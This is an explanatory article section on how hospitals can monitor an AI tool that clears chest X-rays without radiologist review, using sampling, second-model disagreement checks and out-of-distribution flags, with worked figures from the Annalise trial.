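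### Can monitoring replace review of each case?

Monitoring an AI tool becomes harder once radiologists stop reading the scans it clears, because there are no longer reports to compare its results with. The hospital then has to pay someone to read a sample of those scans, or wait for patients to return with a disease the tool missed.

In the Annalise trial, the five sites together cleared about 240 X-rays a week. If a radiologist read one in ten of these, she would expect to find about three significant misses a year, or about six if the tool's miss rate doubled. But even at the original rate, she would find six or more in about one year in ten, so the sites could not be confident that the tool had become worse. Over that year, the doubled rate would have caused about 31 extra misses among all the cleared X-rays.

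Automatic comparison with radiologists' reports can also exaggerate how often an AI tool misses abnormalities. In the same trial, software that sorted the reports into normal and abnormal made 412 labelling errors among the disagreements that the experts reviewed. Without the expert review, the AI tool would have appeared to miss abnormalities more than twice as often as it actually did.

Brady and colleagues recognise that monitoring after the event lets errors continue until there is enough data to reveal them. They suggest two faster checks. Software can test whether a new image resembles those the tool learned from and send unusual ones, such as an X-ray of a patient with one lung, to a radiologist. A hospital can also run another AI model on the same images and have a radiologist read any for which the two models' results differ.

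Suppose another model flags 5% of the 12,422 X-rays that the Annalise tool cleared, including half of the 31 significant misses. A radiologist would read about 620 X-rays and could find 15 or 16 of the misses, about one per 40 X-rays read, compared with one per 400 if she read them all. These flagging rates are hypothetical, and two models that learned from similar images may well overlook the same faint nodule. Unlike sampling, though, this kind of check protects individual patients while leaving most of the cleared X-rays unread.

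Monitoring is better suited to faults that affect many patients, such as when a mammography upgrade tripled a tool's recall rate. If the number of X-rays a tool cleared suddenly doubled, a weekly count would show it, and the hospital could switch the tool off and retrieve the affected X-rays for a doctor to read.

Monitoring does not help a patient whose cancer is missed in a rare, isolated error. If a tool consistently misses one small cancer in every 400 X-rays, monitoring can confirm only that the rate is stable. Before a health service stops having doctors read the X-rays that the tool clears, it has to decide how many such misses it will accept in return for the time saved, and who will compensate the patients.
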